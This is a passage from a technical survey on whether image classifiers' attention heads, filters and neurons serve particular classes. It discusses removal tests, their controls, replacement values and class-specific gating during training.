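Related labels tend to end up in the same head. The head with 23 labels had all five labels from each of two CIFAR-100 superclasses (groups of related classes). A random draw of 25 labels would contain 0.015 complete superclasses on average. This is strong evidence against a random division, but it doesn't show that heads divide the labels by class as such. Related classes share visual features, so heads that specialised in features would produce the same pattern.

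Koresh and colleagues found a similar division on Flowers-102, a set of larger photographs of 102 kinds of flower, using a version of the network that reaches 97.2% accuracy. The number of labels assigned to a head grew from 7 in block 4 to 24 in block 5, 50 in block 6 and 68 in block 7. The four heads in block 7 had 18, 20, 16 and 14 labels. On CIFAR-10, no head dominated the accuracy of any label. They suggest that with so few labels each head can handle many of them, so a simpler attention stage might be enough.

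### Chance, and larger numbers of heads

The counts behind these assignments are small. Each of the 256 outputs has 4.1 labels in its clusters on average, so a label appears about ten times, or two to three times per head. If ten appearances fell on four heads at random, one head would have at least twice as many as any other about 24% of the time, or 16% with eleven appearances. Chance alone would therefore assign roughly 20 of the 100 labels to a head, or about five labels per head.

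The 74 labels in block 7 are far above the level expected by chance. But the three heads in block 6 with four or five labels each are at that level, and their labels are scattered over the superclasses much as random ones would be. Koresh and colleagues describe these heads as being in an early phase of specialisation, but chance alone could explain the counts. The estimate of the chance level is rough because it treats labels as equally common and outputs as independent. Shuffling the 256 outputs between the heads many times and repeating the count each time would give a better baseline and take almost no computing power.

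The same group later measured whole heads in *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention* (Gross, Halevi and colleagues, 2025), keeping the weights from all 64 outputs of a head at once. Each head in block 7 recognised about 37 labels, with only 12.5 noise entries, and nearly every cluster contained a single label. Clusters shrink because 64 outputs together can separate classes that a single output cannot. With four heads recognising about 37 labels each, out of 100 labels in total, their sets overlap and the average label belongs to about 1.5 heads.

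Gross and colleagues also varied the number of heads in block 7 while keeping the total number of outputs at 256:

| Heads in block 7 | Outputs per head | Accuracy | Labels per head | Heads per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 80.9% | 37.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 80.6% | 32.4 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 81.0% | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 8 | 80.7% | 15.4 | 4.9 |

Accuracy stays the same while each label spreads over more heads. Gross and colleagues think it very unlikely that many heads would each specialise in a different set of labels, and conclude that networks with many heads don't rely on such a division. Even with four heads, they found that agreement between the whole-head measurement and the earlier counts depended critically on the threshold. The neat split into 23, 15, 15 and 21 therefore seems partly due to the small number of heads and the counting method.

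A result from a language model raises further doubt about whether the head is the natural unit. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a six-block version of BERT, which predicts missing words. In the last block, one head of 64 outputs could correctly predict about 3,500 different tokens (words or pieces of words) at least once, compared with about 23,000 for all 12 heads together. But 64 outputs picked at random from all the heads correctly predicted about as many tokens as a single head, although grouping outputs into heads may still affect which tokens they recognise.

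None of these three studies removes a head from the working network. The silencing takes place in the newly trained classifier, so it shows what a head's outputs could support on their own, not how much the network needs them. A classifier trained on the output of block 6 already reaches 79.7%, so most of the information about the class is present before block 7. The heads of block 7 then add to the residual stream through a projection whose output is small compared with the skip connection. A head could therefore be much better than the others at recognising roses and still have little effect on how well the network recognises them.

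Koresh and colleagues report that in the full network, labels assigned to a head in block 7 have an average accuracy of 82%, compared with 78% for the other labels. They interpret this as a benefit of specialisation, but it could equally be that easy classes produce clearer clusters. All the measurements on images come from one group, which used small transformers trained on small datasets, so it is unclear whether a standard ImageNet model would show the same division.

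### Feed-forward neurons shared within a class

Larger models have given better evidence for class preference in their feed-forward stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, looked for a path of neurons, one in the hidden feed-forward layer of each block, that together had the most influence on the correct answer for an image. They scored a set of neurons by scaling all of them from zero up to their actual values $\bar w_1, \dots, \bar w_N$ and adding up the effect on the probability $F_x$ of the correct class:

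$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F_x(\alpha \bar w_1, \dots, \alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha$$

JAS stands for joint attribution score, and $\alpha$ is the scaling factor. The search picks the neuron with the highest score in the first block, then adds the neuron from each later block that raises the joint score most. Because it never revises a choice, it may miss the best path overall.

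Setting the 12 neurons of a path to zero lowered the accuracy of the Base model, ViT-B/16, by 2.4%, while zeroing the most active neuron in each block had almost no effect. In a model of the same size that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, zeroing the path lowered accuracy by 26.5%. Doubling the activations of the neurons on a path raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 2.0%, but a gain would be expected because the search uses the correct label to choose neurons that support the correct answer.

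Wang and colleagues collected the paths of all the images in a class and found that in most blocks of ViT-B/16 a few neurons appeared far more often than others. They then counted how often each neuron appeared for each class, and classes with similar meanings tended to have similar counts. This fits the superclass pattern that Koresh and colleagues found in heads, and it comes from a model trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But Wang and colleagues examined only feed-forward neurons, so their result doesn't show that the pattern holds for attention in this model.

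### Heads that specialise in something else

A head can have a clear role that has nothing to do with classes. Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, examined DINOv2, a vision transformer whose main training uses images without labels. They treated the patches of an image as points joined by links, each as strong as the attention between its two patches. From the link strengths $A$, averaged over both directions, they computed the graph Laplacian

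$$L = D - A$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the total strength of each patch's links. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues assign similar numbers to patches that attend strongly to each other. The very smallest gives every patch the same number, so they used the next three as the red, green and blue of a picture.

These pictures suggested three types of head. In "convolutional" heads, colours change smoothly with position, which indicates local processing. "Semantic" heads outline objects or their parts. "Router" heads produce an almost uniform picture with a few isolated spikes, and Książek and colleagues hypothesise that they collect information and pass it on through the patches where the spikes occur. None of these definitions refers to a class. In the larger of the two models they studied, which has 144 heads, four of the deeper heads met the router criterion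 on between 83% and 98% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Whether these four heads act as routers therefore can't depend much on the class, although the information they pass on might.

Książek and colleagues also cut this model down to six heads and retrained most of the remaining weights. It then classified about 75% of ImageNet images correctly, down from 82% with 48 heads. Six heads can't each serve only a handful of 1,000 classes, so a classifier can perform well without class-specific heads. But DINOv2 learns mostly without labels, and heads might specialize differently in a network trained on labels from the start.

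Attention heads don't automatically specialise even by position or content. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) averaged the attention maps of each head in DINOv2's last layer over ImageNet's validation images and found that most heads concentrated on the centre. They then added two training losses that linked selected heads to randomly chosen regions of an image. Different heads came to favour different positions, and the model got better at separating objects from their background but slightly worse at classification.

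In models that combine images and text, attention heads often seem to correspond to attributes. *DeAR* (2026) describes each head in the last four layers of such a model's image encoder by the text phrases that best fit its output. It separates heads with one clear visual attribute from mixed ones.

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) scored attention heads against chosen sets of words in the language model inside LLaVA, which answers questions about images. A language model has a direction in its internal space for every word or word piece it can produce. For each head, they approximated its outputs over many images using the directions for a set of words, such as the class names of a dataset, adding at each step the direction that best fitted what was still unexplained. The head's score is the share of the variation in its outputs that this approximation explains.

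They then reversed the sign of the outputs of the 16 highest-scoring heads. Accuracy fell to 28% of its normal level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and to 1% on a set of traffic signs, but only to 94% on a set of textures. Reversing 32 heads chosen at random from the same layers had little or no effect. The drops show that the selected heads matter. However, reversing a head's sign is harsher than removing the head, because later layers then receive the opposite of the usual signal.

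The heads selected for MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, appear to deal with digits in general and to serve all ten classes. Of all the heads selected for either dataset, 68% were selected for both. Reversing the SVHN heads hurt MNIST accuracy even more than reversing MNIST's own heads, leaving 12% of its normal level. Detecting a preference for "7" over "3" would require separate scores for each class name.

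*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one head at a time changed the logits only slightly for most samples. It concludes that many heads together pass information from the image to the text.

### Reading internal states as class scores

All the measurements by Kanter's group depend on a newly trained classifier. An alternative is to use the classifier the network already has, the matrix $E$ with one row per class that turns the final class token into logits. Every other token in the residual stream has the same length, so one can multiply it by $E$ as well:

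$$p = E\,x$$

The result $p$ is a list of class scores for any token $x$ at any depth. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, brought this technique from language models to image classifiers.

Vilas and colleagues measured how highly the correct class ranked in each token's list. In the last block of ViT-B/32, the correct class came first for 60.7% of the patch tokens, even though only the class token goes to the classifier. The figure was 67.0% for ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, and 90.4% for a model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. When they blocked attention between different patches in ViT-B/32, its figure dropped to 0.1%. Blocking attention from the patches to the class token changed nothing. The patches therefore build up their class information by exchanging it with each other.

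A patch can score high for a class without showing the object. The correct class came first for 71.9% of the patches on the object, but also for 56.2% of those in the background. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's patches from the input, the background figure was still 38.7%. The network has evidently learned to associate a class with its usual surroundings, much like a filter that responds to planes because of the sky behind them.

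The same multiplication works on the weights of attention projections. Each of the 768 numbers that the heads produce for a token scales one row of the output projection, which is then added to the residual stream. Multiplying the row by $E$ shows which classes it would raise, without running any images. Vilas and colleagues found that in deeper blocks the rows matched particular classes significantly better than in a network with random weights. The matches were weaker in the attention stages than in the feed-forward stages, but the most active attention rows supported the correct class in more of the tokens. In the last blocks, more than 70% of the predictions made by the attention stages matched none of the five most active rows, so they generally came from combinations of rows, which makes it hard to attribute a head's class preference to any one row.

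Vilas and colleagues also compared their method with newly trained linear classifiers, the kind of tool Koresh and colleagues use. In some inner layers of ViT-B/32, the trained classifiers recovered the class from a token better than their method did. But when they removed tokens in order of those classifiers' scores, the order did not significantly predict how much the tokens mattered to the network's output. A trained classifier can pick up information that the network does not use, and the clusters in a single-node matrix may partly reflect such information.

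### Whether patches have to be decodable

Using $E$ on inner tokens also assumes that patches encode class information in the same form that the classifier reads from the class token. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this assumption on many trained models. For each image, they compared the correct class's average score on the object's patches with its average score on the background. They called a model aligned if the object scored higher in at least two-thirds of the images, and inverted if it did so in fewer than one-third.

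Of the 25 classifiers in the main comparison, 19 were aligned, most of them on more than 90% of images. Two fell in between, and four were inverted. DeiT-B/16, a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, was aligned on 92.2% of images, while the smaller DeiT-S/16 was aligned on only 1.4%. Two models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimisation method, were also inverted. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the inversions, since nearly all the classifiers exceeded 88% accuracy on these images. All the CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions, were inverted.

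The pattern can also differ between classes in the same model. In the second-to-last layer of one large DINOv2 model, the patch scores were inverted for animals, while for other classes the object and the background scored about the same. Differences between classes in that layer's patch scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the model recognises each class.

Schaffer and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial images and found that the same data could lead to an aligned or an inverted network depending on the random seed. To explain this, they constructed a toy transformer with one attention stage, where a number $\alpha$ sets how that stage scales the patches' content on its way to the class token, and the other weights compensate. They proved that for every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \le -1$ the network computes the best possible classifier with exactly the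 same logits, so a training loss that depends only on the logits can't distinguish between these networks. However, the object's patches score higher on average when $\alpha$ is positive, and the background patches score higher when $\alpha \le -1$. This difference disappears as $\alpha$ grows very large in either direction.

The toy model is much simpler than a real transformer and doesn't predict which pattern a real one will have. The study also doesn't overturn the earlier findings on the models that Vilas and colleagues used, since ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are all aligned on more than 97% of images. But it does mean that researchers should check a new model's alignment before trusting the scores. This check requires only a set of images with the objects marked.

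Schaffer and colleagues tested tokens, but their argument also applies to heads and projections. When a head in an early block writes to a patch token, later attention stages can rescale that output or reverse its sign before it reaches the class token. A row of the output projection that seems to lower the score for "plane" when multiplied by $E$ could therefore end up raising it.

The reading is safest in the last block, for what a head writes into the class token. If $o_h$ is the head's output for that token, $W_h$ is the part of the output projection that belongs to the head, and $e_c$ is the row of $E$ for class $c$, the head's direct contribution to the logit is

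$$e_c \cdot (o_h W_h)$$

up to a rescaling by the final normalisation. No later attention stage can change it, although the last feed-forward stage also receives the head's output and may add to the effect or cancel part of it. Averaging this number over the images of each class would give a table like the single-node matrix, with no new classifier to train.

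## Testing by removal whether a class depends on a part

Finding out whether a class such as "plane" depends on a part of the network requires removing that part and counting how many planes the network then misclassifies.

### The procedure and its controls

A removal test for the class "plane" has five steps.

1. Rank the parts by how much they seem to matter for planes. One can use a measure of class preference, or remove each part on its own and record the damage.
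2. Remove the highest-ranked part, then the top 5, 10 or 20 together.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on planes.
4. Measure its accuracy on every other class.
5. Remove random sets of the same size from the same layers and compare.

Removing several parts at once matters because parts can stand in for each other. Morcos and colleagues trained some small networks to memorise random labels, using dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. When they later removed units, accuracy barely fell until the share removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off, then fell quickly. Such a network probably keeps just enough copies of its information to survive dropout. Removing one unit at a time would have made every unit look unimportant.

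The images used to rank filters should differ from those used to measure the effect of removing them. Among hundreds of filters, a few will seem important for planes by chance, and they will seem important again when tested on the same images. Bau and colleagues therefore ranked filters on training images and measured the damage on held-out ones.

Step 4 is needed because some parts matter to nearly every class. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, removed single attention heads from a model with 12 blocks of 12 heads. Removing one head in the first block dropped "macaw" from the model's top five answers for a picture of a macaw. But the same head was one of the two most important on average over 1,000 images from 20 classes. It makes each patch attend to itself, which seems to be useful whatever the picture shows.

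Removing a random set of units shows how much damage any removal of that size would do. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing sets of connected units that represent visual concepts lowered the accuracy of vision transformers by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81.

A stricter comparison also matches the parts' activity. Parts chosen for a class preference may be more active than average, and removing a very active part can disturb the network regardless of what information it carries. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, controlled for this in language models that listen to a recording and judge whether the speaker is cognitively impaired. For each set of class-preferring neurons, they drew 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer. Only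 7 of the 24 selected sets shifted the models' decisions significantly more than the random sets did. For the eight sets with the strongest effects, they drew another 20 random sets matched for how often and how strongly the neurons activated, and six of the eight also shifted decisions significantly more than these did. The same design would work for filters or attention heads.

A part can respond selectively and still fail such comparisons. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examined a vision transformer that reconstructs images and found neurons that respond selectively to speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar pictures. In a comparison with six control sets, restoring 36 of these neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

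Finally, the test should leave the rest of the network unchanged. Retraining after a removal tests instead whether the network can learn to do without the part. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed a tenth of the neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, and then retrained the networks. When ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 lost the tenth with the largest weights, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, and did not recover. Retraining restored accuracy after the removal of any other tenth, so a class can depend on a part that the network could easily learn to replace.

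### What to put in the part's place

Zero is the usual replacement value, and it suits a filter followed by a ReLU because the ReLU outputs zero when the filter's pattern is absent.

Setting a part's output to zero can mislead when that output is never close to zero. Suppose the output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. It carries little information about the image, but the next layer was trained with a value of about 5. Setting the output to zero could do a lot of damage and make the part look important. Fixing it at its mean of 5 would remove the same information while keeping the value within the range the next layer was trained on.

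For a filter that is usually off, zero is a more natural replacement value than the mean. A filter that outputs 2 on planes and 0 on the nine other classes of CIFAR-10 has a mean of 0.2, so fixing it at the mean adds a weak plane signal to every picture of a frog. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found the mean more damaging than zero in their convolutional networks.

The third option is to copy in the part's activation from another image. This value is realistic for the part, but it may not fit the other parts' activations, and it brings in information about the other image. The result depends on the image chosen, so one should average over many. Copying between images of the same class helps check whether the damage comes from losing class information. If replacing one plane's activation with another plane's does as much damage as using a frog's, that loss can't explain the damage.

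Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these options on ViT-B/16, whose accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images was 80.3%. Replacing a random half of the outputs that the heads produce before the output projection lowered accuracy to 48.7% with either zeros or means, and to 47.7% with each output's most common value. These differences are far smaller than the variation between random selections. Most of the outputs vary symmetrically around zero, so their means are close to zero. Copying in activations from another input, an image of random pixels, lowered accuracy further, to 39.3%. This result doesn't show what activations from a different photograph would do.

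In a transformer, which parts are removed seems to matter more than whether they are replaced with zero or the mean. For convolutional filters, it is safer to try both zero and the mean.

### Ski resorts in a scene classifier

The ski resort result above comes from the most complete removal test on an ordinary classifier. Bau and colleagues used a VGG-16 trained on 1.8 million photographs. They set the filters in its last convolutional layer to zero one at a time, ranked them by how much each removal harmed recognition of "ski resort", and then removed larger and larger sets.

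| Filters removed | "Ski resort" against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The middle column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly calls something else. A network that never answers "ski resort" gets 0% of the first and 100% of the second, so it scores 50%. If false alarms are rare, a score of 81.4% means that the network recognises about 63% of ski resorts, falling to about 28% without the four filters and about 7% without the 20. Removing those 20 filters, 4% of the layer, therefore removes nearly all of its ability to recognise this class.

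Accuracy over all scenes fell by only 0.7 percentage points, but most of that loss must come from classes other than ski resorts. Ski resorts are one of 365 classes, so misclassifying every one of them would lower overall accuracy by 0.27 points. The overall average doesn't show whether the remaining loss of at least 0.4 points is spread evenly across the other classes, where it would hardly be noticeable, or falls mainly on a few similar scenes with snow and mountains.

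In the reverse test, Bau and colleagues removed the 492 least important filters and kept only the 20 most important. Balanced accuracy for ski resorts fell by just 3.7 points, which suggests that the 20 filters are nearly sufficient for the class as well as necessary. But balanced accuracy can stay high even when a network mistakes many other scenes for ski resorts. A network that recognised 80% of ski resorts and mistook a quarter of all other scenes for them would score 77.5%. The damaged network identified only 2.1% of scenes correctly, so it may well have made many such mistakes.

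Bau and colleagues found the same pattern as for ski resorts when they repeated the test for all 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important filters lowered the score for that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 filters lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

Adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly to make a network misclassify it, gave some independent support to the removal tests. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It weakened the activations of filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those of filters for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the filters whose activations changed most were those the removal tests had identified as important to the original class and the false one. The attack method does not use the importance ranking, so this agreement is a good sign that the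 ranking reflects how the network works.

### The dispute over selective filters

Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had concluded from removal tests that selective filters matter little. They removed units one at a time from three networks and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small fully connected network for MNIST, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In the convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it was negative, as described earlier. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective filters might even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network could be misleading.

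A layer-by-layer analysis showed that most of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage came from the early layers. In later layers, where class-specific filters are most common, the two were unrelated. The evidence that selective late filters are harmful is therefore much weaker than the overall correlation suggests.

Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the damage has to be measured for each class. When they removed a filter that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on the 365 scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy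 on at least one class by over 10 points, while no single removal in that layer lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

Both results can be true because averaging over many classes dilutes the damage to any one of them. The bed filter's two largest losses add up to 38 points, but averaged over 365 classes they come to only 0.1 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing more selective filters does less damage to overall accuracy, but they also found that it does more damage to the class affected most. The class-by-class test is therefore the right one for finding out whether classifying planes depends on a filter.

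Dilution explains less for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. If removing a filter lowered accuracy on planes by 20 points, overall accuracy would fall by 2 points, which should be visible. Batch normalisation may be part of the explanation. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that adding it to AlexNet reduced the damage to single classes from removing single filters. Dropout on AlexNet's last convolutional layer had an even stronger effect, although filters in the layer before it then became more important to particular classes. Training therefore partly determines how much a class depends on one filter.

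Any removal changes some answers at random, and with only 200 test images for each of the 365 classes, the worst-hit class will always lose a few points by chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues controlled for this by describing the layer's output in a rotated coordinate system, in which each coordinate is a random mixture of all the filters, and removing one coordinate at a time. There are as many coordinates as filters, and the network works exactly as before until a coordinate is removed. Removing real filters did more damage to single classes than removing random mixtures, so the filters themselves must carry class-specific information.

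They also removed sets of filters, adding to the set at each step the filter whose removal hurt a chosen class most. Removing five filters lowered performance on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets made almost no difference. They seem to have chosen the filters and measured the effect on the same images, which would make these numbers somewhat too high. Bau and colleagues later avoided this problem and still found large effects.

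A filter's selectivity for each class is a useful but unreliable guide to which class will be harmed most by removing the filter. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the filters of three networks to predict the most harmed class from these selectivities. On two other networks, it was right for 38% of the filters, far more often than guessing among 365 classes would be.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes later work that confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when units were removed cumulatively. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that redundancy between units may explain the difference.

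### Contributions and the "dog" mode

Ranking parts by removing each one separately takes many passes through the data. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, rank them by their contributions instead. A part's contribution is the effect of its activation (its output for an image) on a chosen result, such as the highest logit. In the first worked example, the filter's single activation of 2 contributes 1 to the plane logit and −0.6 to the frog logit.

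For a part in an earlier layer, no single weight leads to the logit. The simplest estimate of its contribution to a logit $y$ multiplies the activation $h_j$ by the gradient, which measures how much the logit changes when the activation changes slightly:

$$C_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

In the last layer, where the logit is a plain sum, this is exactly what the logit loses when one sets the part to zero. Elsewhere it can go wrong. If later layers respond fully at an activation of 1 and the part is at 2, a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero, although removing the part would matter. Melander and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which add up the effects while the input changes gradually from a baseline image to the real one:

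$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The contributions of all the parts in a layer then add up to the difference between the real image's logit and the baseline's. Using ten steps to approximate the integral, they computed the contributions of every channel in the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in about four hours.

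Melander and colleagues next looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together, which they call modes. They trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each image's list of positive contributions from a few modes at a time, without using class labels. To find the modes for a class, they checked which ones were active mainly on images of that class. They then removed the channels with the most weight in those modes.

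For "black widow", a spider, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced the network's accuracy on the class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could classify black widows and little else. The test for dogs used the sum of all modes whose activity had a correlation of more than 0.2 with dog images. Removing the channels of this combined "dog" mode in the later blocks made the network unable to recognise dogs, again with little effect on other classes. When only these channels were kept, the network could still recognise dogs, but its accuracy on everything else fell to nearly zero. Such results make removal attractive as a way to switch off a class in a trained network.

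Modes based on contributions also worked better than modes based on activations, because fewer channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognising the class. One would expect this if many channels are active on dog images without helping the network to recognise dogs.

Two design choices probably make the method look better than it is. Melander and colleagues found the modes on the validation images and tested the removals on images from the same set. In their main comparison, they also measured damage to other classes on one randomly chosen class at a time. A class chosen at random from 1,000 is rarely a close relative of the target, such as another spider when the target is a spider, so the comparison could miss damage to related classes.

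The method was less effective on ViT-B. When Melander and colleagues removed an entire attention or feed-forward stage from one block, performance fell by only about 10%, because of the skip connection. Removing selected attention outputs in the last few blocks had roughly half that maximum effect on the target class. Removals from the residual stream itself had a larger effect.

Activations in the residual stream were also a misleading guide to what a class depends on. In the deeper half of the model, removing the numbers most active for a class hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Some of these numbers apparently make the model less likely to predict the class that activates them.

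They found little sign that whole heads specialise. For each image, they measured how unevenly the contributions were spread over a block's 12 heads and compared this with 12 random groupings of the same outputs. The spread over the real heads was slightly more uneven, but the difference was well within the variation between images. This agrees with earlier doubts about whether the head is the natural unit for class preference.

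### Removing feed-forward neurons by class

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, tested the feed-forward neurons of a ViT-Base model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, whose classes are grouped into 20 superclasses such as fish or insects. For each superclass, they calculated the ratio of every neuron's average absolute activation on that superclass to its average on the whole dataset. They then removed the neurons with the highest ratios until accuracy on the superclass had dropped by a set amount. (Their printed formula inverts the ratio and would select the neurons least specific to the superclass, which is presumably a misprint.) On average, they selected 12.5% of the neurons for each superclass.

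With a target drop of 50%, the damage fell mainly on related classes. Insects and other invertebrates lost accuracy together, as did fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles. The losses were not symmetric, since removing the neurons for superclass A could hurt superclass B more than removing B's neurons hurt A. This can happen when one class has more features to rely on than the other. Suppose reptiles rely on some neurons for scales and others for legs, while fish rely only on the neurons for scales. Removing the reptile neurons would leave fish with none, but removing the fish neurons would leave reptiles with the neurons for legs. Finding out how two classes share parts therefore requires removing each class's neurons in turn and measuring the effect on the other class.

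With a target drop of 80%, the removals became much less selective. Pochinkov and colleagues think the attention layers, which they left untouched, still supplied a strong signal about the class, so the pruning had to remove more and more general neurons to suppress it. This is plausible, since attention also carries class information, but the model may instead have run out of neurons that serve mainly one superclass. Pruning the attention outputs as well would help distinguish the two explanations.

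An overlap between the neurons selected for two superclasses need not be learned. Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the selection on a model with random weights and found a broadly similar pattern of overlaps, because pictures of similar things activate similar neurons even without training. Training did change the pattern, though. For example, two superclasses of vehicles had little overlap in the random model and considerably more in the trained one.

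### Removing one attention head at a time

Li and colleagues removed a head by setting all its attention weights to zero, so it added nothing to any token. They also removed only some of the weights, such as those between the class token and the patches, to see which mattered.

One example image shows a person in sunglasses and a jersey. The model correctly predicted "sunglass" but also gave "jersey" a high probability. Removing head 9 in the last block greatly reduced the probability of "sunglass", while removing head 10 greatly increased it. The class token attended to the face in head 9 and to the jersey in head 10. Removing only the attention between the class token and the patches reproduced most of both effects.

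A second image suggests that head 9 is not specific to sunglasses. It shows an overskirt in front of a fence, and the model's top two answers were both kinds of fence. Removing head 9 in the last block sharply raised the probability of "overskirt", because the class token had used that head to attend to the fence. So the head supported the right answer in one picture and a wrong answer in the other. It may pick out some prominent region of the image, whatever the class. Each result comes from a single picture, and Li and colleagues did not measure how removing a head changes accuracy over the whole sunglasses or jersey class.

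Removing one head at a time can also miss heads that matter. Li and colleagues found a head in the second block that makes every patch attend to the patch above it. Removing it strongly changed the output of its own attention stage but barely affected the final answer, because a head in the third block does much the same thing. They point out that a head might be important only once another head is gone. Testing every pair would catch some of these cases, but the model's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so it would take about 70 times as many runs as testing the heads one at a time.

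## Training filters and attention to serve particular classes

Standard training doesn't control which filters or attention heads a class depends on. Constraining the network during training can give a class its own filters or heads. The most direct method for convolutional filters is Liang and colleagues' Class-Specific Gate.

### The Class-Specific Gate

The method adds a matrix of gates $G$ to the last convolutional layer, with one row per class and one column per filter. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, $G$ has 10 rows and 64 columns. The entry $G_c^k$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of filter $k$'s output passes when the image belongs to class $c$.

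Ideally, every column would contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that each filter served exactly one class. Liang and colleagues relax this because similar classes share features and because gradient descent can't adjust a value that has to be either 0 or 1. They allow any value from 0 to 1 but require at least one entry in each column to equal 1, so every filter is fully open to at least one class.

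During training, images take one of two paths. On the standard path, they pass through the network as usual. On the gated path, the network looks up the row of $G$ for the image's true label and multiplies each filter's activation map by its gate. For a picture of a plane, the gates let the plane filters through and block the frog filters. The joint loss is

$$L(\theta, G) = \mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde y) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{CE}(y, \tilde y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\|G\|_1, g)$$

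where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\tilde y$ is the prediction on the standard path and $\tilde y^G$ the prediction on the gated path. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class $y$ a low probability. $\|G\|_1$ is the sum of all the gates, and $d$ is zero as long as this sum stays at or below the bound $g$, then grows with the excess. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the two extra terms.

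The last term closes gates, while the middle term keeps open the gates that the gated path needs to recognise each class. Each of the $K$ filters needs one fully open gate, so the sum can't fall below $K$, and $g$ has to be at least $K$.

After every gradient step on the gates, the method divides each column by its largest entry and clips the results to between 0 and 1. Suppose a step leaves a filter with gates of 0.8 for "car", 0.4 for "truck" and −0.1 for "frog". Division gives 1, 0.5 and −0.125, and clipping changes the −0.125 to 0. Without the division, the penalty on the sum could shrink all of a filter's gates together.

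Following the formula directly would mean running both paths at every step, but Liang and colleagues expected this to converge poorly. The gates block most filters, so the gated path produces much weaker gradients than the standard path. They therefore alternate between the paths. On CIFAR-10, one epoch (a full pass through the training data) in every three uses the gated path and updates both the weights and the gates. The other two use the standard path and update only the weights. Accuracy fluctuates at first, then settles slightly above the level they reached by running both paths at once.

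The gates also affect how filters behave on the standard path. If a frog filter is active on images of planes, the final layer receives its signal on the standard path but not on the gated one. The same final weights have to work on both paths, which is easiest if the frog filter stays inactive on planes.

The gated path needs the true label, so at test time, when the class is unknown, the network uses only the standard path. Trying all ten rows in turn wouldn't help much, because the final layer can learn to infer the class from which filters a row lets through. If only the plane filters can pass, for example, it can learn to output "plane" whenever any of them is active, even weakly. High accuracy on the gated path would therefore prove little about the filters. A switch that works after training needs a signal other than the true label, such as a key supplied by the user.

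### Accuracy and specificity with the gates

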